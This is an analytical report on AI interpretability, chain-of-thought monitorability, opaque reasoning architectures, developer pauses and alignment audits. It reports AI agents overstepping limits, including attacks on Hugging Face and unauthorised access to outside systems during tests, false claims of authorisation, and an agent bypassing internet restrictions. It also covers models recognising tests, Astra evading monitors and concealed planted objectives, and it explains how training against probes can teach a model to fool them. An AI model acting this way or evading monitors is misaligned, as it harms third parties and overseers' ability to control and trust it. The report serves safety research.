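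Two of the failures that Ameisen and colleagues describe would matter in an audit. In the first, Haiku refused a request for a program that searches for passwords, which had been disguised with odd capitals and misspellings. Almost everything the method found on the disguised words was unexplained error, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. In the second, Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options. The method traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but did not show how Haiku identified that option. That step depends on where the model attends, which the method takes as given.

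### Making a finished model's attention sparse

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, work on the part that circuit tracing leaves out. In ordinary attention, every earlier token contributes at least a little to the current one, so a circuit can draw on dozens of heads and positions. Draye and colleagues added a gate between each pair of tokens in each head. It opens with probability

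1 / (1 + e^(−m))

where m measures how well the current token's query matches the earlier token's key. A match of 3 opens the gate 95 percent of the time, and a match of −6 opens it 0.25 percent of the time. A closed gate lets nothing through.

They then trained finished models further to minimise the number of open gates while keeping the loss below a limit. The procedure closes more gates when the loss is below the limit and reduces the pressure to close them when the loss is above it.

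| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the original model | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Limit set for the sparse version | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Gates open on average | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Training time on one H100 chip | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their limits, and the sparse OLMo-7B scored about as well as the original on several benchmarks. Circuits became much smaller. Explaining 90 percent of GPT-2's preference for the right answer when it copies a sequence of letters took 61 heads in the original and 9 in the sparse version. Across tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between tokens. Combining sparse attention with cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 cut the time to trace one answer from hours to minutes.

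The loss in capability is small, but it may matter to a developer in a close race. Based on the slope Guide Labs measured for ordinary models, offsetting a rise from 2.25 to 2.29 would take (2.29/2.25)^(1/0.060), or about 1.3, times as much training compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that is a delay of a little over two months. This conversion is rough because the slope comes from other models and other text. A developer could also set a stricter limit and accept slower post-training.

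*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists the need to start from a trained language model as the main limitation of this approach. For adoption, that need is closer to an advantage, because a developer can leave its main training run unchanged. Other limitations matter more. The MLP neurons remain as hard to read as before. The main experiments used passages of only 64 and 512 tokens. In a preliminary test, a model with 1 billion parameters kept its ability to retrieve facts from texts of up to 8,192 tokens, but frontier models handle far longer ones. Draye and colleagues also left it to future work to combine the method with reinforcement learning. Frontier developers make heavy use of this technique, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs.

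An auditor gains more if the developer deploys the sparse version than if it only studies it. Only about 40 to 50 percent of the most important heads were the same in the sparse and original GPT-2. For individual connections, the overlap was 5 to 10 percent, compared with 2 to 5 percent for randomly matched heads. This low overlap makes the sparse version a poor guide to the original, though Draye and colleagues don't consider it a failure, because they want training to reorganise the computation into something simpler. If the developer deploys the sparse version, the auditor can examine the product itself, which neither bridges nor replacement models allow.

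### Using interpretability to guide training

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, wants to use them to control what a model learns. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026) describes this approach, called intentional design. The main example is a text that solves a maths problem in the style of a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts would teach the model both maths and pirate speech. Goodfire breaks each update to the model into the features of a sparse autoencoder by measuring how strongly the update pushes along each feature's direction. In principle, a developer could then keep the part that improves maths and discard the rest.

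Simply blocking the pirate directions doesn't work, because the model learns to represent pirate speech in another direction. Goodfire reports that other algorithms avoid this problem, but the essay doesn't describe them in detail.

Intentional design gives developers a commercial reason to invest in interpretability, since it could produce better models from less data. Researchers told Olah they wanted this kind of practical help. However, the finished model would be as opaque as any other.

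It could even become harder to audit, for the reason critics gave for doubting Steerling-8B. Suppose a developer builds a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations and detects when the model is making something up. If training penalises the model whenever the probe reacts, the model can avoid the penalty either by becoming more truthful or by changing its activations so that the probe no longer detects the fabrication. Goodfire accepts that simple versions of the method fail in the second way.

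The essay's first remedy is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model. Training cannot change the copy's activations directly, so the model can change the probe's reading only by changing what it writes. Goodfire reports that this method reduced fabricated claims, kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning and left the probe able to detect fabrications in the trained model too. These are the company's own results, and the essay gives no error rates. People can check for fabricated claims against the facts and so find out if the probe has stopped working, but nobody has a comparable check for whether a model has hidden aims.

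The second remedy is to train with one set of tools and test with another. Training tools run constantly, so they must use little compute, whereas a test before deployment can use slower, more thorough tools, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length. Goodfire concedes that the most successful tools so far rely on the same assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent the two sets can be. It describes all such solutions as hypothetical and says they need extensive testing before anyone uses them on a frontier model.

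### What a stand-in can certify

A developer would normally check a substitute by comparing it with the original model on familiar inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether agreement on familiar inputs carries over to unfamiliar inputs. They trained two-layer transformers to close brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. They then simplified the second attention layer in three ways: keeping only the main directions in which its keys and queries vary, replacing each key and query with the nearest of a few typical ones, or letting each token attend only to its best match.

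| Test | Original model | Simplified versions |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar bracket patterns | Perfect accuracy | Nearly always the same prediction, even with keys and queries cut to four dimensions |
| New patterns | Almost perfect accuracy | The first two methods often give different predictions |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% accuracy | Keeping eight dimensions fails in some cases that the original gets right; attending only to the best match does slightly better than the original |

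A stand-in could therefore hide a dangerous ability of the original if it generalises worse than the original does, or a fault if it generalises better.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models trained on Java code. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. In those cases, simplifying a single attention head reduced agreement to 75 percent on Java and to as little as 61 percent on the other languages. More deeply nested Java produced no clear gap.

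Simplification probably keeps whatever accounts for most of the variation in a model's activations. In the bracket models, this included coarse information such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, which may be enough for familiar patterns. The finer detail that the model needs for new patterns accounts for little of the variation, so it gets lost. Including more unusual examples when building the stand-in might help, since the first two methods relied on a sample of training sequences. But the method of attending only to the best match used no data, and it still behaved differently from the original model on deeper nesting.

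These models were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit at once might cause larger gaps. Anthropic, however, trained its largest transcoder on about 16 billion tokens and required it to match the original at every layer, which may make it more robust. But Ameisen and colleagues warn that a transcoder with no error on its training data could still have learned a fundamentally different function and might fail on unfamiliar inputs.

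The problem is serious for audits because a developer can already observe how its model behaves on familiar inputs. An auditor needs a stand-in mainly for inputs that nobody has tried, and nobody has checked the stand-in on those inputs either. High average agreement between the model and the stand-in offers little reassurance. Suppose a model does something dangerous on 1 input in 100,000, and a stand-in never does. In a test on a million inputs, the two would differ about 10 times and agree on 99.999 percent of the inputs. If the test happened to contain no dangerous inputs, they could agree on the whole test.

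A stand-in is more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If studying it suggests that the original will fail on a certain kind of input, the auditor can try that input on the original. This worked for the bracket circuit, where a weakness found in a sparse model also appeared in dense ones. But the original may have a mechanism for deception even if the stand-in has none. Training a bridged model only on examples of deception would not solve this, because the original might deceive in ways the examples don't cover.

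### What the substitutes cost

| Substitute | Reported cost | Effect on the deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges to a whole model | A sparse partner needs 100 to 1,000 times the compute of an equally capable dense model | None |
| Bridges for a few behaviours | Unknown | None |
| Cross-layer transcoder for a 9-billion-parameter model | 6.9 × 10²¹ operations, or about 3,800 hours on one H100 | None |
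| Sparse attention for a 7-billion-parameter model | 14 days on one H100 | Slightly higher loss, if deployed |
| Intentional design | Not reported | Meant to improve it |

Ameisen and colleagues estimated the transcoder figure for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. It is about 9 percent of the compute Guide Labs used for Steerling-8B and about 0.6 percent of the compute used for LLaMA3 8B. At an assumed $3 an hour, it would cost less than $12,000. Their estimate for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma is about one-eighteenth as much. If the amount of text grew in proportion to the model, the compute for ordinary training would grow by a similar factor between those sizes, so the transcoder's share might stay roughly constant. That assumes a larger model doesn't need disproportionately more features, but 30 million features still left a large error for Haiku.

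People's time may cost more than compute. Even after the method removes the less important parts, its account of one answer often contains hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day interpreting each circuit by hand, in models far smaller and sparser than Haiku. Automated tools may reduce this work, but they would also reduce it for models built to be interpretable.

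In the earlier invented example, adopting an interpretable frontier model brought $1.5 billion in benefits but cost $7 billion, mostly in lost market position. A substitute that cost $30 million and left the product unchanged would pay for itself if it brought just a fiftieth of those benefits. A developer that cares only about profit therefore has good reason to choose a substitute, even one that provides much weaker evidence, unless a buyer or regulator insists on evidence about the deployed model.

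## What developers did when legibility or safety had a price

A purely profit-seeking developer would choose a cheap substitute. It is harder to tell how real developers behave when legibility requires a sacrifice, because no frontier developer is reported to have chosen between an interpretable architecture and an opaque one at full scale. Their closest decisions concern the reasoning that models write out in words, architectures that reason without words, and pauses in training after accidents.

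### Written reasoning came almost free

Since 2024, leading developers have built reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces a token. If a problem takes more steps, the model can write down an intermediate result and then use it to continue. A model that can't multiply 47 by 36 in one pass, for example, might write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, then add them to get 1,692.

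Developers trained models to reason in writing because it made the models more capable. Chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well an observer can use that reasoning to predict or detect what a model does, had the great advantage of being a by-product of this training. It is a weaker kind of legibility than sparse or concept-based designs aim for, because the computation behind each word stays as opaque as before, and the text may leave out or misstate what led to the answer.

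The reasoning text was useful in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes one agent's reasoning. The agent noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, says in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …* (Kahn, 2026) that reading such text was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened.

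### How developers tried to protect it

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and several other organisations, argued that written reasoning offers a unique but imperfect opportunity for oversight. It also recommended that developers consider how their design decisions affect monitorability. The recommendation is the closest the industry has come to endorsing legibility as a reason to prefer one design over another, but it came from individual researchers and did not commit their employers to anything.

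During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rewards a model for the result of its reasoning but tries not to grade the reasoning itself. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, explains why in *An Alien Mind*. If a grader penalised the model for writing down a bad intention, the model could learn to leave the intention out of the text and still act on it. Training a model against a probe carries the same risk. OpenAI also hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users. Text that customers read has to meet a company's standards for tone and content, so showing the reasoning to users would eventually create pressure to train it.

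Under the rule, OpenAI gave up a training signal and its customers lost a view of how the model reached its answers. But hiding the reasoning also helped OpenAI commercially, because rivals can train their own models on reasoning they can see. Pachocki says that preventing this was a motive, but that monitorability mattered more. Outsiders can't easily separate the two motives, so the decision is weak evidence that OpenAI would accept such losses for legibility alone. Hiding the reasoning also left outside auditors dependent on OpenAI for access to the full text of it.

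The rule has been hard to follow. Pachocki writes that models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, which blurs the boundary OpenAI wanted to keep. The essay *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* notes that Anthropic accidentally put training pressure on its models' reasoning.

In late 2025, OpenAI researchers found that a smaller model that reasons at length could match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model was easier to monitor but took more compute to run. They called the cost of keeping reasoning readable the "monitorability tax". A developer could therefore gain some legibility without changing the architecture, but would incur the tax with every answer. In Gan's model of the race, even a doubling of inference costs slows a laboratory's research a great deal.

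### Astra and Mythos 5.2

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

OpenAI measures monitorability by giving a second model, the monitor, Astra's reasoning, its actions, or both, and checking how much of the misbehaviour the monitor catches. Monitors that saw only the reasoning caught less than they had with earlier models, partly because Astra writes less reasoning. Monitors that saw only the actions did somewhat better than before. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model,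 as reporting significantly lower monitorability at most output lengths, even when the monitor saw both reasoning and actions. Tomek Korbak, who works on monitorability at OpenAI, maintains that the monitors the company uses, which see both, still work reliably.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that Astra was by far the best GPT model at solving mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning. The result may be too high, because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Other researchers can't repeat the measurement because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra with reasoning switched off. The institute had too little time to finish its tests of Astra as an agent.

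People disagree about why monitorability fell. OpenAI attributes the decline to greater intelligence, and denies that it trained on the reasoning directly or that architectural changes were responsible. Korbak found that Astra's control over its written reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. He also found that, across several generations, this control rose together with the ability to solve problems without writing out the reasoning. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* accepts that capability explains much of the decline, but argues that the drop is too large to fit the earlier trend, so something else must have contributed. It points out that OpenAI's explanation would be worse, if correct, because a developer can reverse a training mistake but won't willingly reverse a gain in intelligence.

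Written reasoning was cheap while models needed it to solve hard problems. A model that can solve the same problems with less writing is cheaper to run, and a developer that wanted more text to read would have to pay for tokens the model doesn't need. Even paying for more text might not make the model easier to monitor. Telling Astra to be more monitorable did not make it so, although telling it to be less monitorable had an effect. If OpenAI's explanation is right, the safety tax θ in the model by Jensen and colleagues would be high for this kind of safety.

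OpenAI's release of Astra is probably the clearest public case of a frontier developer accepting less legibility in a more capable model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers had signed the 2025 paper, which described written reasoning as valuable but fragile. Pachocki still calls monitoring it the company's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work. Developers that place less value on readable reasoning would presumably release such a model too.

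But as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the company had no equally capable model that was easier to monitor. Its alternative was to delay the release while it looked for a remedy that might not exist. OpenAI also argued that Astra was safer overall. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged about half as often as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* objects that some of the evidence for Astra's good behaviour comes from reading its reasoning, which had become a less reliable source.

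In the system card, OpenAI also promises not to let monitoring deteriorate beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned. The card doesn't specify the limit, so nobody outside the company can tell how close Astra came to it.

Anthropic faced a similar decision two months later. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misalignment risk is acceptable, starting from the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to reason and act without their overseers noticing. When a model can solve more problems without writing down its reasoning, overseers have less to examine. In November the company released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, a version with stricter safeguards. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the system card reports that covert capabilities had grown, but not enough, in Anthropic's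 judgment, to invalidate the argument.

thezvi mostly agrees with that judgment but worries about how Anthropic reaches it. For each new model, the company describes what has changed since the last one and asks whether its earlier conclusions still hold. If every change is small, it may go on accepting the same argument after the changes have added up to something that should overturn it. Legibility could disappear in this way without anyone ever deciding to give it up. The commercial attractions of each release are much easier to see. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises output up to 30 percent faster than the previous models', at a lower price.

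### Architectures that reason without text

A developer could also build a model that needs much less written reasoning. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, passes text through the same block of layers several times before producing a token. Nobody can read what passes from one loop to the next, which researchers sometimes call "neuralese".

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a way to measure how much unwritten reasoning such a design allows. It builds on a concept from Google DeepMind researchers, which is roughly the longest sequence of steps a model can carry out without putting anything into words. An ordinary transformer with 100 layers can take at most 100 layer-steps between one token and the next. If the model instead runs 20 of those layers six times, it can take 80 + 20 × 6, or 200. Running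 them 100 times raises the limit to 2,080. The developer changes only the number of loops, so a model that begins with a little unwritten reasoning could later have a lot.

The Information, a technology publication, reported in early September 2026 that Astra used recurrent depth. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI disputed the report and said that Astra's sparser written reasoning was unintentional. Pachocki and several colleagues objected that the report had caused undue alarm, since OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki wrote that the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. One commentator compared this to adding layers, which developers have always been free to do.

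If Pachocki's account is right, OpenAI held back from a more efficient design partly for the sake of legibility. That would be the best evidence so far that a frontier developer will accept a less efficient architecture for this reason, and the loss of efficiency could be large. Kahn reports that, in studies, looped transformers have matched standard ones using 50 to 90 percent less computing power. If the whole saving applied to training a frontier model, a developer that kept to standard transformers would need 2 to 10 times as much compute as a rival that used looped ones. With compute growing fivefold a year, that would put the developer ln 2 / ln 5 to ln 10 / ln 5 years behind its rival, or about 5 to 17 months.

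OpenAI may have given up less than this. It used some recurrent depth, so it kept part of the benefit. Results from research models may not carry over to a model of Astra's size, and training with many loops may be so difficult that OpenAI would have stopped at a small number anyway. Only OpenAI knows how much better a deeper version would have been. No other leading developer is known to use the technique in a frontier model, but they may have rejected it on principle, failed to make it work or not disclosed it.

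Critics were more worried about the precedent than about Astra itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research warned that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence massively. His colleague Alex Mallen thought companies would find it very expensive to return to models that think in ordinary language once their agents had learned to reason and communicate without it. Opaque reasoning also protects a company's methods from imitators, which gives the company another reason to keep using it.

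### Restraint that depends on rivals

*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* describes readable reasoning as both a private and a public good. A developer benefits from seeing what its own agents are doing, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, but much of the benefit goes to others. According to the essay, laboratories will therefore probably give up too much readability by default, and they are unlikely to all keep using only a little recurrence if models work better with more.

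Several OpenAI employees have asked for a joint commitment. Korbak wrote that the day a frontier laboratory trains a large recurrent model would be among the darkest of the current era, and that he would love the laboratories to promise never to do it. His colleague Jasmine Wang called for a standard covering several laboratories. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged Pachocki to lead the work on one because, in remarks quoted by Kahn, he thought it needed "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI had been discussing possible standards with outside organisations.

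These statements fit the assurance game better than the prisoner's dilemma, since the researchers seem willing to give up the opaque design if their rivals do too. However, the researchers expressed their own views, and safety staff probably value restraint more than their employers do.

Micah Carroll, who works at OpenAI on the risks of AI that improves itself, gives a more self-interested reason for restraint. He expects monitorability to become a bottleneck for responsible developers, because the harm a slightly misaligned model can do grows with its capabilities. The essay also suggests that irresponsible developers would face the same bottleneck, since few customers would rely on a system nobody could monitor.

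An agreement to limit depth, like one about sparsity, would be fairly easy to check, because an inspector who knew a model's architecture could calculate its opaque serial depth. Redwood Research wants companies to disclose how much unwritten reasoning their architectures allow, and opaque serial depth would give those disclosures a common scale. But if OpenAI is right about Astra, monitorability fell substantially and the architecture contributed little to the fall. In that case, a limit on depth would prevent the most extreme designs, but monitorability could keep falling.

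### The pauses of 2026 and a weaker pledge

Developers have been more willing to accept delays after an accident. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment, as Axios (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI (September 2026) says in *Path to Astra* that it held its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. VandeHei and Allen write that the company slowed its most advanced training to strengthen security. Anthropic (August 2026) said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused for several weeks its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise.

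A broader pause followed in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reported that an agent had got past a restriction on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and inference with tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, September 2026) linked the pause to incidents earlier in the summer and reported that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

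In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope during internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October.

These decisions count against the simplest version of the economic argument, that competition prevents developers from ever slowing down. Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until safety standards are shared across the industry. But OpenAI acted because of how its models had behaved, in the outside world or in tests. It has not reported holding back a model because people could not understand how it worked. An agent that exceeds its instructions is also a worse product and a legal risk to the company that sells it, so OpenAI would have borne much of the harm itself.

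Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, once contained an unconditional pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on February 24, 2026 dropped that pledge. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

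The new condition resembles the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leading team chooses more safety the further ahead it is. It also shows that a promise may be unreliable when nobody knows how much the developer would have to give up to keep it. Six months later, Anthropic paused some of its training anyway, but it could choose which environments to stop and when to restart them. The old pledge would have required it to stop for as long as the safeguards were missing, whatever its rivals did. A commitment to an interpretable architecture would be more like the old pledge than the August pause.

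### One-off costs and standing costs

The formula for converting compute penalties into delays also makes it possible to compare the pauses with the cost of interpretable designs. If rivals' compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by a factor of 5^(2/52), or about 1.06, in two weeks. A lasting compute penalty of 6 percent would therefore set a developer back about as far as OpenAI's two-week pause did, assuming that the pause delayed all of its progress:

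| Decision | Approximate delay | How often the developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training for two weeks | 2 weeks at most | Once |
| Add a concept module that increases compute by 4 percent | 9 days | In every model |
| Deploy a model with sparse attention (about 1.3x) | 2 months | In every model |
| Refuse looped transformers, if they save 50 to 90 percent of training compute | 5 to 17 months | In every model |
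| Train with sparse weights (100x) | 2.9 years | In every model |

In terms of delay alone, the pauses suggest that a leading developer could tolerate the interpretable designs with the smallest penalties, if those penalties stayed that small at the frontier. The pauses are not evidence that a developer could tolerate sparse weights, whose delay would be about 75 times as long.

A pause and a less efficient architecture can cause the same delay but cost different amounts, however. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer spends $50 billion a year on compute and that a two-week pause leaves half of its chips idle. The pause costs about $1 billion once, or less if the developer can use the chips for something else. An architecture with a 6 percent compute penalty on both training and use would cost about $3 billion every year, and more as spending grew. The developer can also end a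 pause when it has fixed the problem or when a rival gets too close, but it can't change the architecture until it trains another model.

OpenAI has accepted one ongoing expense: automated monitoring for misaligned behaviour in all external use of Astra that involves tools, which it says has a "significant compute cost". This is better evidence than the pauses that a developer will keep paying for oversight after an emergency has passed. But the monitor runs separately from the model and doesn't reduce its capabilities, so OpenAI can pay for it without giving up its lead, and can scale it back at any time. An interpretable architecture would probably require OpenAI to give up some capability as well. Its limit on recurrent depth may be the only case in which a frontier developer has already made that trade, and OpenAI has not published how the limit affected capability.

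## What post-hoc methods have found in real models

Developers have little reason to give up capability for an interpretable architecture if auditors can already find what they need in an ordinary model. Since 2025, researchers have tried post-hoc methods on models with planted faults, and developers have used the methods on commercial models before release and after accidents.

### The auditing game

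Planted faults make a good test because the researchers know the right answer. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and trained the model on documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases. The model also exploited the others, which it had only read about. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores, whether or not this helped the user. Further training taught it to conceal the aim.

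Four teams investigated the model without knowing the aim. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three identified the aim. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the outputs, did not.

The successful teams combined several tools. Sparse autoencoders pointed them to features connected with reward models, searches of the training data turned up the invented documents, and unusual prompts drew out the behaviour. A follow-up study compared eight techniques, one of which needed no access to the model's activations. The model's training in concealment had covered its replies as an assistant, so the researchers had it write the user's side of a conversation instead, and it revealed much more.

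The game is weaker evidence than it looks that auditors need white-box access, although it is often cited for that claim. The fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights, so nobody can tell which of the two it needed. With only four teams, the result could also be due to chance. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the fourth. The training data also contained documents that openly described the planted biases, and no such documents would exist for an aim that a model picked up by accident.

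### What a clean audit is worth

Later tests used more models, and AI agents did the auditing. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic had an agent play the original game with tools for questioning the model, analysing data and reading features. A single agent found the root cause 13 percent of the time. Pooling the findings of many investigations raised this to 42 percent.

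These rates limit what an auditor can conclude from finding nothing. Suppose that 10 percent of some group of models have a hidden objective, and that the audit detects one with probability d and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the probability that a model has a hidden objective is

0.1 × (1 − d) / (0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9)

If an audit with a 13 percent detection rate finds nothing, the probability that the model has a hidden objective falls only from 10 to 8.8 percent. It would fall to 6.1 percent with a detection rate of 42 percent, and to about 0.6 percent with a rate of 95 percent.

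*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests auditing tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. White-box tools sometimes helped the auditing agent, but it did best with black-box tools, especially ones that had another model write a wide variety of prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own did little to help the agent. The behaviours were harder to find when the researchers had planted them by training on demonstrations instead of synthetic documents, and harder still when the models had been thoroughly trained to conceal them. Marks and colleagues had relied heavily on documents, so their auditing game was probably one of the easier cases.

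Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar result in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to use a fact, such as the user's sex, but deny knowing it. In most settings, the most effective way to extract the secret was to write the first few words of the model's answer and let it continue.

On this evidence, looking inside a model helps an auditor less than the auditing game suggested. But these tests favour black-box tools, because each planted fault shows up in the model's answer to a suitable question. A model that behaves well only during tests would be harder to audit, and developers have seen signs of this behaviour in their own products.

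### Tests that the model recognises

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic found that the model often recognised safety tests as tests. The model remarked on this in about 13 percent of its conversations with an automated auditor. Good results on such tests are hard to interpret, since the model might behave worse when it believes the situation is real.

Researchers at Anthropic looked for directions in Sonnet 4.5's activations that represented a situation being fake or a test, and then suppressed them. Researchers usually suppress a direction by subtracting it from the activations, whereas the steering that Guide Labs tried adds one. With these directions suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often in some tests. Its good behaviour had therefore depended partly on recognising the test, which nobody could have established by reading its answers.

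In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, names this work first among the cases that shaped his approach. The work required only a few directions and a way to check that changing them changed the model's behaviour, rather than a full account of the model.

The result is limited for the same reason. The researchers could suppress only the representations they had found, so another one might still have encoded that the situation was a test. Subtracting a direction can also disturb computations unrelated to tests, and that disturbance may have caused some of the added misbehaviour.

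Recognition is harder to find when the model never mentions it. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, Anthropic detected some of it with natural language autoencoders. These turn activations into a written description instead of a list of features, and researchers train them to recover the activations from the text. The descriptions are much quicker to read than feature lists, but like any post-hoc account, they may not be faithful. Fluent text can leave out whatever the autoencoder fails to capture, and readers can't easily notice the omission.

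In July 2026, Anthropic researchers reported a broader finding about where unspoken reasoning takes place. They argued that language models have something like a global workspace, a term from cognitive science for a small shared store of information that many mental processes can use. They found it with a method called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, in which each entry gives how much one number changes when another changes slightly. If x is a list of activations in an early layer and y is a later result, then for small changes

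change in y ≈ J × (change in x)

where J is the Jacobian. Researchers can use such a table to estimate what an early activation will lead to many layers later.

According to the paper, the workspace holds only a few concepts at a time, which the model could put into words and uses for multi-step reasoning. For example, a model asked for the currency of the country whose capital is Lima has to identify Peru before answering, even if it never writes the word. If "Peru" is in the workspace, a researcher can read it there, and replacing it with another country should change the answer.

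This is promising for audits because a plan to deceive someone would presumably take several steps, and an auditor could look for it in a small part of the model. But the researchers also found that models do much of their processing more automatically, outside the workspace, so a bad habit that training had made automatic might never appear in the workspace.

### Investigations of the 2026 incidents

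After an accident, investigators know what the model did and want to know why. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

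SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes the investigation. Anthropic read the models' written reasoning, questioned them afterwards and restarted the incidents from certain points in a simulated environment, sometimes after altering the record of what had happened so far. In two cases, the researchers also showed the evidence to a fresh copy of the model that was not pursuing the task:

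| Model | During reruns or questioning | Fresh copy shown the evidence alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Treated results as coming from real systems 1% of the time and from a simulation 72% of the time; ignored the question otherwise | Judged 79% of the results to be real |
| Internal research model | Concluded again in 75% of reruns that it was not on the real internet | Judged that 66% of the evidence pointed to a real environment |
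| Opus 4.7 | Acknowledged a real environment 89% of the time, but claimed to be authorised 75% of the time | Not reported |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Said that the target was built for the exercise (79%) or was a real machine included in it (21%) | Not reported |

Comparing the columns shows that Mythos 5 could recognise a real system when it had nothing at stake, but hardly ever did so in the middle of the task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and names recklessness as the other main factor. Stronger evidence that the environment was real only raised the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm from 10 to 17 percent. When the researchers told it outright that its actions affected the real internet, it never repeated the attack.

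An auditor could learn all of this without looking at the model's activations. Anthropic described the biased reasoning and reported that newer models have less of it, but when it searched its reinforcement learning environments for the cause, it did not find a definitive one.

Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and identified three of the four incidents, but the scan had missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those in a second pass. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A monitor that read activations would also have to find a few serious cases among a great many harmless ones.

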